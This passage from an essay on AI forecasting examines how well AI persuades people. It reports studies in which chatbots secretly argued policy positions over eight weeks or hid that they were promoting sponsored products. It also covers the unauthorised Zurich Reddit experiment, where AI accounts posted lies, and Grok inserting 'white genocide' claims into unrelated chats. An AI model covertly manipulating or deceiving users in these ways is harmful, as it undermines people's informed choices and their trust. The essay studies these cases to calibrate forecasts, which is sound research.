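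Many forecasters also treated a skill as indivisible. Some early AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, but chess turned out to need very little of it. Persuasion has separate parts too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions, such as signing real petitions, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. AI could change both, but there was no sign that larger changes in opinion came with larger changes in action. The strategy that was best at changing opinions was worse at changing behaviour than all eight strategies designed to change behaviour. The answer to whether AI "can persuade people" could therefore depend on whether a study measures opinions or actions.

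Dividing a skill too finely can also cause errors. McKinsey forecast separate dates for machines to understand language and to reason about emotion, although one kind of program learned both from the same text.

Finally, some forecasters confused what machines can do with what machines feel or what people want. Jefferson and Lee were talking about what machines feel, and Colvin about what people want. Their claims could all be true even of a machine that comforts people perfectly. This confusion seldom makes a prediction fail, but more often leads people to treat an untestable claim as evidence about jobs.

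The assumption about method seems to explain the most, because it also explains why so many predictions failed soon after developers began training programs on huge amounts of text. It does not explain Frey and Osborne's mistake in 2023, because they knew about the new method and expected it to run out of data.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study shows why a model may not be enough, since they trained theirs on their own judgements.

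### Persuasion as a test of vague tasks

It is fairly easy to check whether a program runs or a sum is right, so developers can tell whether a model is improving at such tasks. It is much harder to check whether a research plan is wise. Tadepalli calls tasks like this "fuzzy" and thinks persuasion can help show whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to them. There is little evidence either way, because fuzzy tasks are hard to score.

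Persuasion is, in his view, a rare case in which researchers can compare experimental results with what happens in elections and propaganda campaigns. AI beats experts in the experiments but has had almost no visible effect in public life. If high scores are such a poor guide to real-world persuasion, they may also be a poor guide to performance on other vague tasks, such as AI research.

One objection is that AI may have persuaded so few voters because so few talked to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a relevant field experiment. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government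 payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version over the same period, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

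The researchers chose basic income because it comes up easily when people discuss work, money or AI. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40% of participants given the secretly persuasive version never saw basic income mentioned.

This supports the objection about reach, but reach is only part of the explanation. If the hidden arguments affected only the 60% who saw them, those people moved by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), which is about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a discussion. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that had similar hidden instructions. These participants had a reason to stay on the subject,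 and the chatbot moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations.

People may also be unusually hard to persuade about politics. Shoppers want to talk about products, so a sales chatbot doesn't have to change the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that participants chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when the chatbot was free to promote it in any way. Labelling the products and warning participants lowered this only to 56%, a difference that could have been due to chance. As with basic income, persuasion worked less well when it was hidden, and participants chose a sponsored product 41% of the time when the chatbot was told to hide its intentions.

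Controlled tests can also underestimate a model. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o's arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human users. In the unauthorised Zurich experiment, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing real users' minds. The measures differ, and the Zurich accounts posted lies that would have been out of place in OpenAI's test. Still, Tadepalli's argument would lead us to expect the model to do worse with real users than in the controlled test.

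Typed persuasion is also a doubtful example of a vague task, because the experimenters get a number at the end of every conversation, which makes it easier to check than most research plans. If it is not a vague task, AI's success in the experiments and its lack of influence in elections are both weak evidence of how well it will do at tasks without such feedback.

Tadepalli could answer that getting people to listen is part of persuasion, and that canvassers have to do it on every doorstep. That is a good answer, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that an experiment that pays people to listen can't show how well a machine would do the whole job, because the machine doesn't have to get them to listen. A test of AI research would have the same limit if someone else had already chosen the question.

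### Forecasts of socially demanding work in 2026

Current forecasts still divide jobs that require social skills much as Frey and Osborne did in 2013. The US government projects fewer telemarketers and more mental health counsellors by 2034, which implies that machines will take over scripted conversations with strangers first, while people will still handle long conversations about personal problems.

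These are forecasts of employment, so they depend on demand, law and wages as well as on what machines can do. Linch rates the skill itself, placing AI between the typical person and the typical professional as a persuader. This is one researcher's judgement, and he acknowledges that it is uncertain. He thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

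The estimate would be compatible with the job projections if AI stopped improving, but a projection to 2034 has to allow for eight more years of progress. Forecasters also tend to start from old evidence. The results of the contests with debaters came out in June 2026, but some of the models in them dated from 2024 and 2025.

### How to state a limit that can be scored

Armstrong and Sotala recommend turning a broad claim about AI into the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, without weakening or strengthening it to suit one side. They also point out that experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right. Brooks applied both ideas in a list of predictions published on 1 January 2018. Each prediction had a date, such as "no earlier than 2023", and Brooks promised to review them every year until 2050.

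In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that nobody would demonstrate a conversational program that kept track of a long context and avoided obvious repetition before 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Depending on how much context the prediction requires and how much repetition it allows, Brooks was either right or wrong by a few weeks, which is excellent for a forecast made five years ahead. At about the same time, McKinsey predicted that machines would not understand language as well as a typical person until 2027 at the earliest.

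A dated forecast can't be checked unless people agree on what would prove it wrong. Brooks also predicted that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea" of humans in the way a six-year-old does. By 2024 GPT-4 was solving false-belief tasks about as well as six-year-olds, but anyone could object that this was not a real idea, or that GPT-4 was not a robot. His prediction that no robot before 2048 would *seem* as attentive and faithful as a dog is easier to test, because researchers could ask dog owners whether a robot seems that way.

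The subtitle of Tadepalli's article contains a current claim about a limit: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". A forecaster could make the second half testable in six steps:

1. **Choose one kind of claim.** This one is about capability. It says nothing about whether a machine understands its listeners or whether companies ought to let it persuade them.
2. **Describe the setting.** People use a chatbot for their own purposes and choose what to talk about. Researchers may pay them to use it, but not to discuss a particular issue.
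3. **Choose a measure and a comparison.** Researchers compare opinions on one policy between users of a chatbot with instructions to argue for a side and users of an ordinary one.
4. **Set a threshold in advance.** A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would be more than four times what Velez and colleagues found, but less than half the effect of their open conversation.
5. **Give a date and a probability.** The date could be the end of 2030, and the probability 80%.
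6. **Say what happens if nobody checks.** Without this step, the claim would succeed if researchers lost interest. The forecast could be void unless at least three suitable experiments appear.

The resulting forecast is much less catchy than the subtitle. It assigns an 80% probability that, by the end of 2030, no preregistered experiment lasting at least eight weeks, with at least 2,000 users who choose their own topics, will find that a persuasive chatbot shifts opinion on a policy by 0.15 standard deviations or more. The forecast is void if fewer than three such experiments appear.

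A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a claim an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it holds and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One score is little evidence of a forecaster's judgement, but twenty or thirty would start to show whether their 80% claims come true about 80% of the time.

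It also helps to write down the reason for a forecast. Here, the reason is that people seldom bring up a given policy, and a chatbot that keeps doing so will annoy them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. If a company found a way of changing the subject that users didn't mind, the forecaster should lower the 80% forecast without waiting until 2030.
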